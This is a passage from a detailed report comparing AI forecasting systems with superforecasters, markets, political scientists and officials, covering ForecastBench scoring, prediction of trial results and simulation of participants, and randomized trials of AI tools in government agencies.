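For a market question, the difficulty is the market's squared error on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market price implies a 70% chance of an event, a forecaster predicts 80%, and the event happens. The forecaster's error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. A forecaster who matches a market probability of 95% scores zero, however easy the question was. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

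The published table converts the result into a Brier Index on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

For market questions, C is their average difficulty, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Adding C gives 0.0596, so their index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6. The overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores, so these 57 market questions together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions.

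### The finding of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another LLM then analyses the models' reasoning and produces a final probability.

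The test compared each system's accuracy with that of the superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but the evidence for parity is clearly stronger for Cassi than for the others.

AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named company to rank above them on market questions. The Institute considers the July result more important because LLMs have a natural advantage on dataset questions, which largely involve looking up numbers and past frequencies. Market questions more often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

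The Institute cautioned that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that extending them to later questions becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that the rankings could change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with AI matching people than with AI beating them.

### The dispute over the human baseline

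Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied later that month in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the Institute compares constantly improving AI with people who "left the track two years ago". It also says that those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts.

A forecast from 2024 doesn't become less accurate with age. But it is difficult to compare with forecasts on other questions, and the comparison depends on the adjustment.

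Dominus checked whether that adjustment was unfair to the superforecasters. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the market is least certain, so the mix of questions could affect the result. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix only moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The check covers only market questions, and it can't show how superforecasters would do today, perhaps with AI help.

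The published index is less reliable for comparing scores from different dates. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the average difficulty of the market questions had risen by more than a third, which lowers everyone's index.

The lack of teamwork is a stronger objection. The Institute uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which gives them the benefit of combining many forecasts but not of discussing them. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. If a ministry can hire a team that debates its forecasts and revises them every week, it needs to know how accurate that team would be, and ForecastBench doesn't measure this.

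FutureEval partly answers both objections, because its Pros make new forecasts every season and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment could still point out that Metaculus had reported large leads for its Pros in every season. That argument no longer holds after the spring and summer results, which came out in September and December. FutureEval still doesn't test how well people revise a forecast over months, since its Pros have only three days.

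Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions, like the one about Messi and Ronaldo, can be answered from a sports database, while its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-term topics with plenty of data. These objections fairly limit how far the result applies to ministries, which often have to look several years ahead. But they don't show that people would do better than AI on long-term questions, because people's accuracy on those is also hard to establish.

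The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. Good Judgment warned that a round like the last one would "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuous contest in which forecasters update their answers and real decision-makers suggest the topics.

### Do the systems just copy the market?

The AI systems may also do well on market questions because ForecastBench gives them the market's price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always moved together exactly.

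A forecaster who just copies the market price does well. Dominus calculated that copying scores slightly lower than the market, because the price forecasters see is ten days old by the time their forecasts are due.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always says 50% | 50 |
| The Institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
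| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the baseline models' accuracy comes from the market price, and they would have done better by repeating that price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than they would have by copying the price.

In a stricter test of 527 entries, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, some of which would succeed by luck. The two strongest entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, both beat the market when tested on their own, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because others had already singled them out.

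Copying market prices therefore explains the scores of many AI systems, but probably not Cassi's lead over the market. It also doesn't give AI an unfair advantage over the superforecasters, who saw the prices too. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right". A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market.

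The Institute did not address copying in its July post, but its scoring accounts for it. According to Dominus, the Institute measures everyone against the market so that a forecaster can rank above the market only by outperforming it. The Institute has also disclosed that access to market prices helps, and has published a leaderboard that excludes models with that access.

The problem matters more to a ministry than to the contest, because no market has a price for whether a new licensing rule would make a third of private clinics close. The models that did poorly without prices lacked the search tools and other software of the leading systems, so their result understates how well a system that a ministry could buy would forecast. FutureEval's bots can search the web, but they may find market prices there. It remains uncertain how accurate the best systems would be on a question that no market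 covers.

### Interest rates

The Financial Times compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI made its forecasts after the decisions, so the newspaper had to limit the information the AI could use to keep the outcomes from leaking into its forecasts.

The AI did about as well as the market. Good Judgment, which is not a neutral source on the test, says the system often cited market prices to explain its forecasts. The newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong. Superforecasters have done better than the market. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier Financial Times article found them 30% more accurate than interest-rate futures in 2024 and 2025.

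One example is the rate cut of September 2025. The superforecasters held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. They were right but gained little, since a forecast of 90% would have had a squared error of only 0.01. If the Fed hadn't cut rates, the 90% forecast would have had an error of 0.81 and the superforecasters an error of 1. A better example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices shifted towards an end to the Fed's rate rises. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecast and were right. An AI that relies on market prices would probably have repeated the market's mistake.

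The test covers one narrow topic with an unusually good market. An AI that matches that market is useful to a finance ministry, but the ministry can look up the market price for free.

### Threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about the state of US democracy. Its paper *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares their forecasts with those of Metaculus users and AI systems. In July, 568 political scientists rated US democracy at 60 out of 100 on average. Metaculus users expected this rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while two AI systems, Mantic and FutureSearch, both forecast 56. The AI forecasts were closer to the recent trend. A correct forecast here would predict expert opinion, not necessarily the health of democracy.

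The forecasts of particular events answer questions closer to those a government might ask. Experts and AI systems both thought it somewhat likely that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a leading opposition figure in 2027 or 2028, but thought a conviction unlikely. Experts and Metaculus users thought it improbable that two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the 2026 midterm elections, while the AI systems thought it more likely.

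The experts' figure was low partly because Bright Line Watch adjusted their new forecasts to correct for past ones that had been too pessimistic. This is sensible, but it means a later comparison should score the original and adjusted forecasts separately.

The forecasters also had different information. According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic's forecasts are from 16 June, the experts' survey closed on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news than Mantic, so if they turn out to be more accurate, the extra time could be the reason. The experts also answered questions about only six events, too few to show whether they or the AI systems are better forecasters.

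### What the results mean for officials

None of these comparisons selected people because they were serving officials.

| Comparison | The people | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Ten Pros with strong forecasting records | Statistical tie |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | Forecasters who chose to enter | First and second place |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | 39 superforecasters, working largely alone in 2024 | Likely parity |
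| Financial Times, July 2026 | Superforecasters and market traders | Level with the market, behind superforecasters |
| Bright Line Watch, July 2026 | 568 political scientists, plus Metaculus users | Forecasts only |

Some of these people may work in government, but they weren't forecasting for an agency, with its deadlines, clearance procedures and secret sources. The Fed's staff and policymakers did not take part in the interest-rate test.

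The superforecasters' Brier score of 0.083 on ForecastBench's market questions is not directly comparable with the Canadian intelligence analysts' 0.074, because the two groups answered different questions. That alone could explain the gap, since the market scored 0.100 on the superforecasters' 57 questions and 0.077 on the full set.

The best AI systems are probably at least as accurate as a typical official on short-term questions that anyone can research from public sources. They have matched people selected for their forecasting accuracy, and few officials were selected that way. This inference is much weaker where officials have secret information or know a government's unpublished plans.

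Speed may matter as much as accuracy. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville also says the systems can be overconfident, make errors in probability and fail to read some web pages. But a ministry has no numerical forecast for many questions, so even an imperfect one could be an improvement.

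He also doubts that the probability of a single outcome is much use to a decision-maker, who needs to know what would make that outcome more or less likely. A minister with an accurate forecast that youth unemployment will rise still doesn't know whether a hiring subsidy would prevent it.

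## Does AI predict the effects of policies better than people?

To decide on that subsidy, the minister needs an estimate of its effect. Choices between options usually depend on such estimates, so they matter more to advice than forecasts of events do, but there is less evidence on how well AI makes them. AI now predicts trial results much better than simple rules do, and in the few studies that also asked people for predictions, the best model did about as well as they did or better. No published study appears to have compared AI with serving policymakers on the same trials.

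### Forecasting a trial from its plan

Researchers often register a plan before they run a trial, stating whom they will study, what they will do and which outcomes they will measure. Vivalt gave LLMs these plans and asked them to predict the results. From 100 candidate records, she kept 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026 and whose plans had enough detail. All but two used some form of randomization. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits by comparing changes in places with and without the policy.

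Working only from the plans, Claude Opus 5 proposed the forecasting questions and GPT-6 Astra checked them for duplicates, unclear wording and wrong units. Each question specified a treatment, a group of people, an outcome and a unit. One question was how many percentage points a set of pricing treatments would add to the chance that a shop visitor bought something.

This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no single matching number in the finished papers. Vivalt's procedure scored each possible match from 0 to 100 without using the forecasts. She kept a question if its match scored at least 60 and neither of two further checks found a clear mismatch, such as a different outcome or time period. After converting the results to standard deviations and removing some unsuitable questions, she had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

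The main danger was leakage, meaning that a model might already have seen the results. Vivalt tested each model only on results that came out after the date its developer gave for the end of its training data. For Astra that date was 30 April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers. The models had no access to the web. Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides, news reports and other sources for early disclosures, and dropped the whole paper if she found one. She then asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none from the 39 papers but did recall results from some papers she had excluded, so this check can catch at least some leaks.

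| Forecaster | Mean squared error, 862 questions | After subtracting the trials' noise, 538 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |

Astra's error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted zero, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers. Removing the trials' noise widens these gaps to 62% and 55%. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, because the models still beat the average of the remaining papers when Vivalt removed those each model had forecast best, up to about half the sample. The choice of model hardly matters as long as it is fairly recent, since five of the six she tested scored between 0.0213 and 0.0235 on these questions.

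Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its mean error 0.098 SD, so a minority of forecasts missed by a lot. If test scores have an SD of 20 points, as in the earlier tutoring example, those errors are about one point and two points. A minister could usually use such forecasts to tell a programme that raises scores by 6 points from one that does nothing. The forecasts would be much less reliable for ranking two programmes with expected gains of 2 and 3 points, which may be the choice the minister faces.

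The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also roughly right. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for five of the models, but only 65.3% of the time for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally came with larger errors, so a ministry could use the width to decide which policies most need a trial. Astra exaggerated the size of effects only slightly. Where its forecast was 0.10 SD higher, the result was 0.086 SD higher on average.

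### How far these results go

Neither simple rule in the table uses any information about the policy. An official who read the trial's plan might beat both rules, and Vivalt's study doesn't show whether Astra would beat the official.

Vivalt also compared Astra with a more demanding statistical method, which predicts a trial's result from earlier trials of the same kind of programme. She applied it to 47 combinations of programme and outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, using an older collection of studies. Its mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But the older studies had found larger effects, which makes errors larger. After she rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035, and Astra's remaining lead could have been due to chance (p = 0.116). So it isn't yet clear that AI predicts better than an analyst who averages the relevant past trials.

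The number of questions also overstates the sample size. Some trial plans included findings from a pilot, and one, for a study of nursing-home admissions, gave racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in how homes had responded. Three papers with such plans supplied 611 of Astra's 862 questions. Because Vivalt weights papers equally, leaving out these three raised Astra's error only to 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero. But the result comes from about twenty papers, and a few that were forecast badly account for much of the error.

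Many of the papers are not about government policy, such as experiments on paying online workers and on whether talking to an AI reduces loneliness. Others are closer to a ministry's work, such as those on support for job seekers. The models also tended to do better when the plan was longer, but an option that a minister is still considering may be only a page or two long, with no description of who would deliver it or how.

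Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, AI forecasts "only need to improve on human forecasts". That is the right test for a ministry with no better evidence. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people tend to overestimate effects, and the officials in the college-savings study overestimated them by a huge margin. But those people were forecasting different trials from Astra, which might have been just as wrong about the savings accounts.

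### Tests that included people

Weibo, a Chinese social network, lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs and twelve people what happened after five changes to this feature. In one change, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible notes that it approved. For each change, the forecasters said whether each of four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, rose, fell or stayed within 20% of its expected level. The expected level came from a statistical model of activity before the change. The forecasters answered 40 questions in all, covering the first two weeks and days 29 to 90 after each change.

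| Forecaster | Share of 40 questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 51.7% |
| Twelve people, on average | 50.0% |
| Anyone who always says "rose" | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

The people knew the feature and saw the same materials as the models, so the comparison is direct, and Astra scored clearly higher. But the people weren't officials, and their 50% is an average of individual scores, so a pooled answer might have done better. The 40 questions also cover only five rule changes, so a forecaster who misjudges one change is likely to get several answers wrong.

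Leakage is a bigger worry here than in Vivalt's study. The last outcome was known by mid-January 2026, more than three months before Astra's training data ended, so Astra may have read about some of the results. The outcomes also weren't strictly effects of the rule changes, because, as Fan and colleagues point out, something else on Weibo could have caused a rise or fall at the same time.

The LLMs also set up simulations of daily activity after each change. The simulated figures had little relation to the real ones, with average correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. An LLM that correctly predicts a rise in benefit applications may therefore be little help in deciding how many staff to schedule each week.

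*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using GPT-4 (released in 2023) and 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. GPT-4 played the part of participants who had seen different messages, and the researchers calculated each effect from the difference in its answers. Its predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, its predictions for 606 effects were less accurate than for the survey experiments but comparable to experts' pooled forecasts.

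These comparisons measure correlation, so a forecaster can score well even if every estimate is too large. The economist Bickley reports that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real size, and that combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

An earlier study shows how quickly this ability appeared. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared LLMs with 119 researchers at predicting 24 effects from an experiment on how people judge men and women who express anger at work. The average of GPT-3.5's forecasts barely correlated with the results (0.07), while GPT-4's average had a correlation of 0.89 and the researchers' 0.87. GPT-4 was no better than the researchers at predicting the size of the effects, with a squared error of 0.03 against their 0.02. The test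 was also easier than it looks, because the results varied mainly with which of six traits people were rating, such as warmth or competence. A forecaster who understood how anger affects each trait would do well.

Lippert and colleagues then tested whether AI help makes people better forecasters. They had 223 volunteers from a university pool forecast the same effects, then revise their answers using either a GPT-4 chatbot or a web search. The chatbot group's median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and the web group's from 0.30 to 0.28. The difference between these improvements could be due to chance. GPT-4's own forecasts had a median error of 0.09, far lower than that of the people who could consult it. Officials with more expertise might start from better forecasts, but a ministry shouldn't assume that its staff will take full advantage of an accurate tool.

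### Simulating the people a policy affects

Vivalt asked LLMs to predict a trial's result directly, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues had an LLM imitate the participants. Imitation can fail badly, though it appeals to ministries because it seems to show how different groups would react.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested AI predictions on two trials that encouraged people in rural Ghana and in Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. GPT-4o and four fairly small open models received a description of each participant and the treatment, then estimated the probability that the participant would get vaccinated.

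In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. Four models given extra training on related vaccination studies and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, without that extra training, predicted 4.2 points, but the trial's results were public before it was trained, so they may have been in its training data.

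The researchers then trained the open models on a pilot made up of a fifth of each trial's sample. The models' predicted effects became much more realistic but were still no better than forecasts made without AI.

| Forecast of the treatment effects | Typical error in Sweden (percentage points) | Typical error in Ghana (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
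| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect | 2.3 | 10.2 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Noise in the trials alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so the trials were too small to distinguish a model that had learned the effects from one that had learned nothing. More capable models might do better, but it would be hard to tell from these two trials.

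In Sweden, the models trained on the pilot were fairly good at predicting which individuals would get vaccinated, but they estimated the effect of the payment at only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Both can be true under the Brier score, because a forecast that is off by 5 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025. A model can therefore ignore a 5-point treatment effect and score almost as well, even though the effect is what the minister wants to know.

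A ministry could make its simulation worse by trying to make it more realistic. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* reports that choosing the prompts whose simulated answers best matched real individuals' answers made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. The sample used to choose the prompts included nobody who had received a treatment, so it contained no information about what treatment does. A government with survey data but no trial would be in the same position.

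In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest using simulations to identify treatments worth trying on real groups. They found that simulated participants in three foreign-policy experiments responded in the same direction as people, and they conclude that a simulation can be informative even when it gets the size of an effect wrong.

LLMs can also get the direction of an effect wrong, especially when the effect is surprising. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested LLMs on published findings from economics and social science and found that the models systematically failed on counter-intuitive cases. Ministers most need advice in these cases, because everyone advising them is likely to share the same wrong expectation. A good average score on trials can hide this weakness if most of the trials turn out roughly as people expect.

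### Will it pass, and who gains?

Before choosing a policy, a minister may also want to know whether it can get through the legislature and who would gain or lose from it. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyCast, a test of both, built from 711 expert analyses and 1,260 laws, regulations and other policies on AI.

The test of predicting whether bills would pass used 99 bills, of which 38 passed. Forecasters were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that they predicted correctly. An LLM that read the bill scored 0.80. A rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, because federal bills pass at a very different rate from others. The LLM reached 0.89 when it also had a list of earlier events, but all of that gain came from the 36% of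 bills with any events on record.

Le and colleagues tested how well models predict who gains or loses from a policy, sorting the affected parties into 12 groups, such as model developers. A small model trained on earlier policies had an F1 of 0.62 for identifying which groups a policy affects. For predicting whether those groups benefit or suffer, its F1, averaged over the possible answers, was 0.85. Much larger models without this training scored at least 0.17 lower on both tasks. A ministry with good records of its past policies might therefore gain more from training a small model on them than from buying a larger one.

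However, the correct answers came from researchers and software interpreting documents and expert analyses, not from measurements of what happened to anyone's income or business. Two people who independently labelled 90 cases agreed on 72% of them, but on 95% of those where both saw a clear benefit or harm. The test included no human forecasters, and its models are well behind today's best.

The researchers also tried giving each interested party its own AI agent. On a version of the test with 34 narrower roles, the separate agents' forecasts were less accurate than those of one model asked about everyone at once, by 0.07 to 0.12 on the benefit-or-harm score. Letting the agents discuss the policy over several rounds did not consistently improve the forecasts.

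### From a trial to a national policy

An adviser could correctly predict the results of every trial and still be wrong about national policy. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists several long-standing problems with learning from trials, including programmes that governments never take up, results that don't repeat in a new setting, and effects on the wider economy.

Suppose a trial trains 200 job seekers, and 20 more of them find work than would have otherwise. If 12 of those jobs would have gone to people outside the trial, the measured gain is still 20, but only 8 more people are working. An AI that predicted 20 would get a perfect score, yet the minister would receive a figure 2.5 times the true increase in employment. The error could grow with the size of the programme, because a national scheme would have many more trainees competing for the same vacancies.

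Poor delivery can also shrink the effect. If a programme affects only the people it reaches:

Average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

If a training trial reaches 90% of the people it is meant to help and raises employment among those reached by 10 percentage points, its average effect is 9 points. If ordinary job centres reach only 40%, the average effect is 4 points, even if the training is just as good. If the training is also half as effective, the average effect falls to 2 points. Officials may have an advantage in predicting this drop, because they may know which offices are short of staff or which computer system keeps failing. An AI won't have this information unless someone provides it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this knowledge makes officials' forecasts more accurate than an AI's.

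The same programme can also work well in one place and badly in another. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) studied job training with tax records covering all American adults from 1999 to 2025. It used machine learning to predict what each trainee would have earned without the training, based on work history, demographics and where they lived, then compared that prediction with actual earnings to estimate the effect. In a check against 37 randomized trials, the method's typical error was comparable to that of the trials and 60% lower than that of older statistical methods.

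They then applied it to places and years without a trial. Effects on earnings varied substantially, even within a single programme, so a trial in one city can be a poor guide to results in another. The largest gains came from programmes that placed more trainees in the kind of job they had trained for. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which gives him an interest in their success, but the check against trials is strong.

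This method measures an effect after people have enrolled, so it can't predict what a new programme would do. But it could help score such predictions. If officials and an AI had both forecast the effect of training at fifty sites, Chetty and colleagues' estimates could show whose forecasts were closer, even at sites where nobody had run a trial.

A pension reform or a new tax system may have neither a trial nor a large group of similar, unaffected people to compare with. The evidence that an AI's 80% ranges contain the result about 80% of the time comes almost entirely from trials with detailed plans. Its ranges for a pension reform might be just as reliable, or they might contain the result only half the time, and a country reforms its pensions too rarely for anyone to find out which.

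## What government trials of AI have shown

Governments have mostly tried AI on tasks easier than predicting the effects of a pension reform. Their staff have used it to answer questions about documents, review research, draft questions for benefit claimants and sort replies to consultations. Most trials therefore test AI as an aid to officials, not as a replacement. The strongest trials are randomized. Others compare one AI-assisted report with one unassisted report, check how often the AI agrees with human reviewers, or ask users whether it helped.

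### Answering questions at a central bank

One of the strongest trials took place at the Central Bank of Ireland. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, recruited 143 staff, about 7% of the workforce. Participants could choose either to answer questions about insurance companies' financial reports or to answer questions by analysing a large insurance dataset. Everyone first did an assessment task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to do the main task with or without a tool built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now old. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the tool.

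| Task and measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 | 17% better |
| Documents, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes | 34% faster |
| Data, average quality score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 | 12% worse |
| Data, average time | – | – | No significant difference |

The 17% gain in quality is quite uncertain. Adjusting for participants' backgrounds and first scores reduced it to 12%, with a margin of error from almost zero to about 24%. Two other statistical methods gave 16% and 18%. Participants also timed themselves, so the measured time saving depends on how carefully they kept track. But they had at most an hour, which may have hidden part of the saving by cutting short the slowest people without AI.

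The tool helped most when the answer was in one section of a report. People who had it did less well on questions that required information from throughout the document. This is worrying for policy advice because a briefing usually has to combine evidence from many places, but newer models may not have the same problem.

Staff who had scored in the bottom half on the assessment task seemed to benefit most. With AI, their average rose from 1.38 to 2.12. Some of that rise was probably not due to AI, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. The comparison for the top half is cleaner. On the main task, those with AI averaged 2.28 and those without it averaged 2.05.

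Staff could already do the data task well without AI, which partly explains the fall in quality. Those without the tool scored 36.5 out of 40, so it could add at most 3.5 points but could take away many more. They also had a spreadsheet with pivot tables, which summarise data and give reliable totals. The size of the drop is a poor guide to how current models would perform, but an AI tool could still worsen work that staff already do well.

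### Unemployment claims in Colorado

A second randomized trial tested AI on casework, which is further from policy advice, but it compared the AI with more than one human baseline. When someone in Colorado claims unemployment benefit, an official often has to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer, for example about why the worker quit. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems, so the researchers used LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from 2024. They trained it on 46,000 examples from the agency's past cases.

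Eight officials drafted questions for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. They were randomly assigned to start with or without it. Each claim went to four officials, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 drafts. Six senior managers and members of the agency's quality team then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included a draft by the AI alone, or the questions the agency had originally sent.

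The AI tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. It sped up some easy claims, but on harder ones, editing its draft used up the time officials had saved. It did not clearly improve quality.

| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Officials with AI against officials without it | No clear preference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Officials with AI against AI alone | Officials with AI (p < 0.001) | 202 |
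| AI alone against the questions originally sent | AI, by 54% to 31% (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Officials without AI against the questions originally sent | Officials, by 56% to 26% (p = 0.001) | 105 |

If the agency had compared the AI's drafts only with its own past work, it would have found the AI ahead 54% to 31% and might have bought the system. But officials in the trial who worked without AI beat the agency's past work by even more. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the eight officials may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog of claims to get through, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study.

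The agency's past work is the institutional baseline. The AI drafts questions equally well in busy and quiet months, so if the agency can't reduce its backlog, the AI's lead over past work is the more relevant result, but that lead is uncertain because there were only 90 comparisons. If the agency can give officials more time, it may get the same improvement without AI.

The trial did not support Green's concern that people defer to automated advice. Officials sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions. Officials may edit less carefully after years of using a tool than during a trial of several weeks.

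As in Ireland, the tool may have helped weaker staff more. Two officials said it often suggested topics they might have missed. Reviewers had rated these officials' unaided drafts below their colleagues', and the gap disappeared when they used AI. But this result comes from only two people, whom the researchers identified from a survey that officials answered after using the tool.

### Two trials of policy work without results

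An Australian trial came closest to testing policy advice itself. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, planned to give 10 to 20 public servants four fictional tasks like those policy staff do, with 30 minutes for each. Each person would do two randomly chosen tasks with AI and the other two without. Senior public servants not involved in the study would mark the answers. The tasks were due to finish in September 2024, but in February 2026 the trial registry still listed the study as ongoing and had no results.

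Even with results, 20 people would be too few to detect a modest improvement. The design is still a good one for an agency to copy with more people, because each participant serves as their own comparison and the markers judge such work in their jobs.

A trial is now under way in Sri Lanka. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (De Silva, 2026) describes a plan to randomly split about 60 mid-level and senior officials, all of whom draft or review policy documents in their jobs, into two equal groups. From September 2026 to September 2027, one group has access to an AI platform that searches government policy documents and evaluations by development agencies, summarises them and links each main finding to its source.

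The researchers measure the main outcomes with a 28-item questionnaire on attitudes to evidence and to AI, and one survey question about how officials use evidence. As a secondary outcome, they will use a coding manual to assess the use of research in policy documents. This measure is more informative because officials can become keener on evidence without using it more.

The Sri Lankan trial has 30 people in each group, so it can reliably detect only effects of at least 0.73 standard deviations. An effect that large would mean the average official with the platform scored higher than about 77% of those without it. The Irish trial's gains were much smaller in percentage terms, so the platform may have helped a little even if the Sri Lankan trial detects no effect.

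### One evidence review, done twice

Ministers often ask for a quick review of the research on a question. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, did the same review twice to test whether AI could speed up the work. Between January and March 2024, two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed research on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They had the same briefing and rules about which studies to include. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers, Elicit and Consensus. Much better systems have since overtaken all four.

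| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| **Total** | **117.75** | **90.5** |

The AI-assisted review took 36% less time to reach a first draft, but 23% less time overall. The government departments that had commissioned the work thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker, and revising it used up about a quarter of the time saved. An agency that measured time only up to the first draft would have overstated the benefit.

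Egan and colleagues judged the two final reviews to be similar in quality, but the reviews cited mostly different studies. One cited 20 studies and the other 22, and only four appeared in both. Measured as an F1 score, their agreement was 2 × 4 / (20 + 22), or 0.19.

We can't tell how much of this difference came from AI, because there was no second unassisted review to show how much human reviewers differ. The topic was broad, the researchers had two weeks to search, and both had to use their own judgement about which papers mattered, so two people without AI might also have chosen very different studies.

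The reviews also agreed less than the researchers' count suggests. Each identified six ways technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues counted four as similar in theme, including "cost barriers". On that theme, the unassisted review found that larger firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted one found that new technology can lower costs and help small firms enter a market. Both can be true, but the first is a reason to subsidise small firms and the second makes a subsidy seem less necessary. A minister might therefore have chosen differently depending on which review she read.

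Only one researcher used each method, so the difference in time or in sources could reflect the person rather than the tool. Egan and colleagues call the trial a case study whose results don't generalise.

### What agreement between reviewers proves

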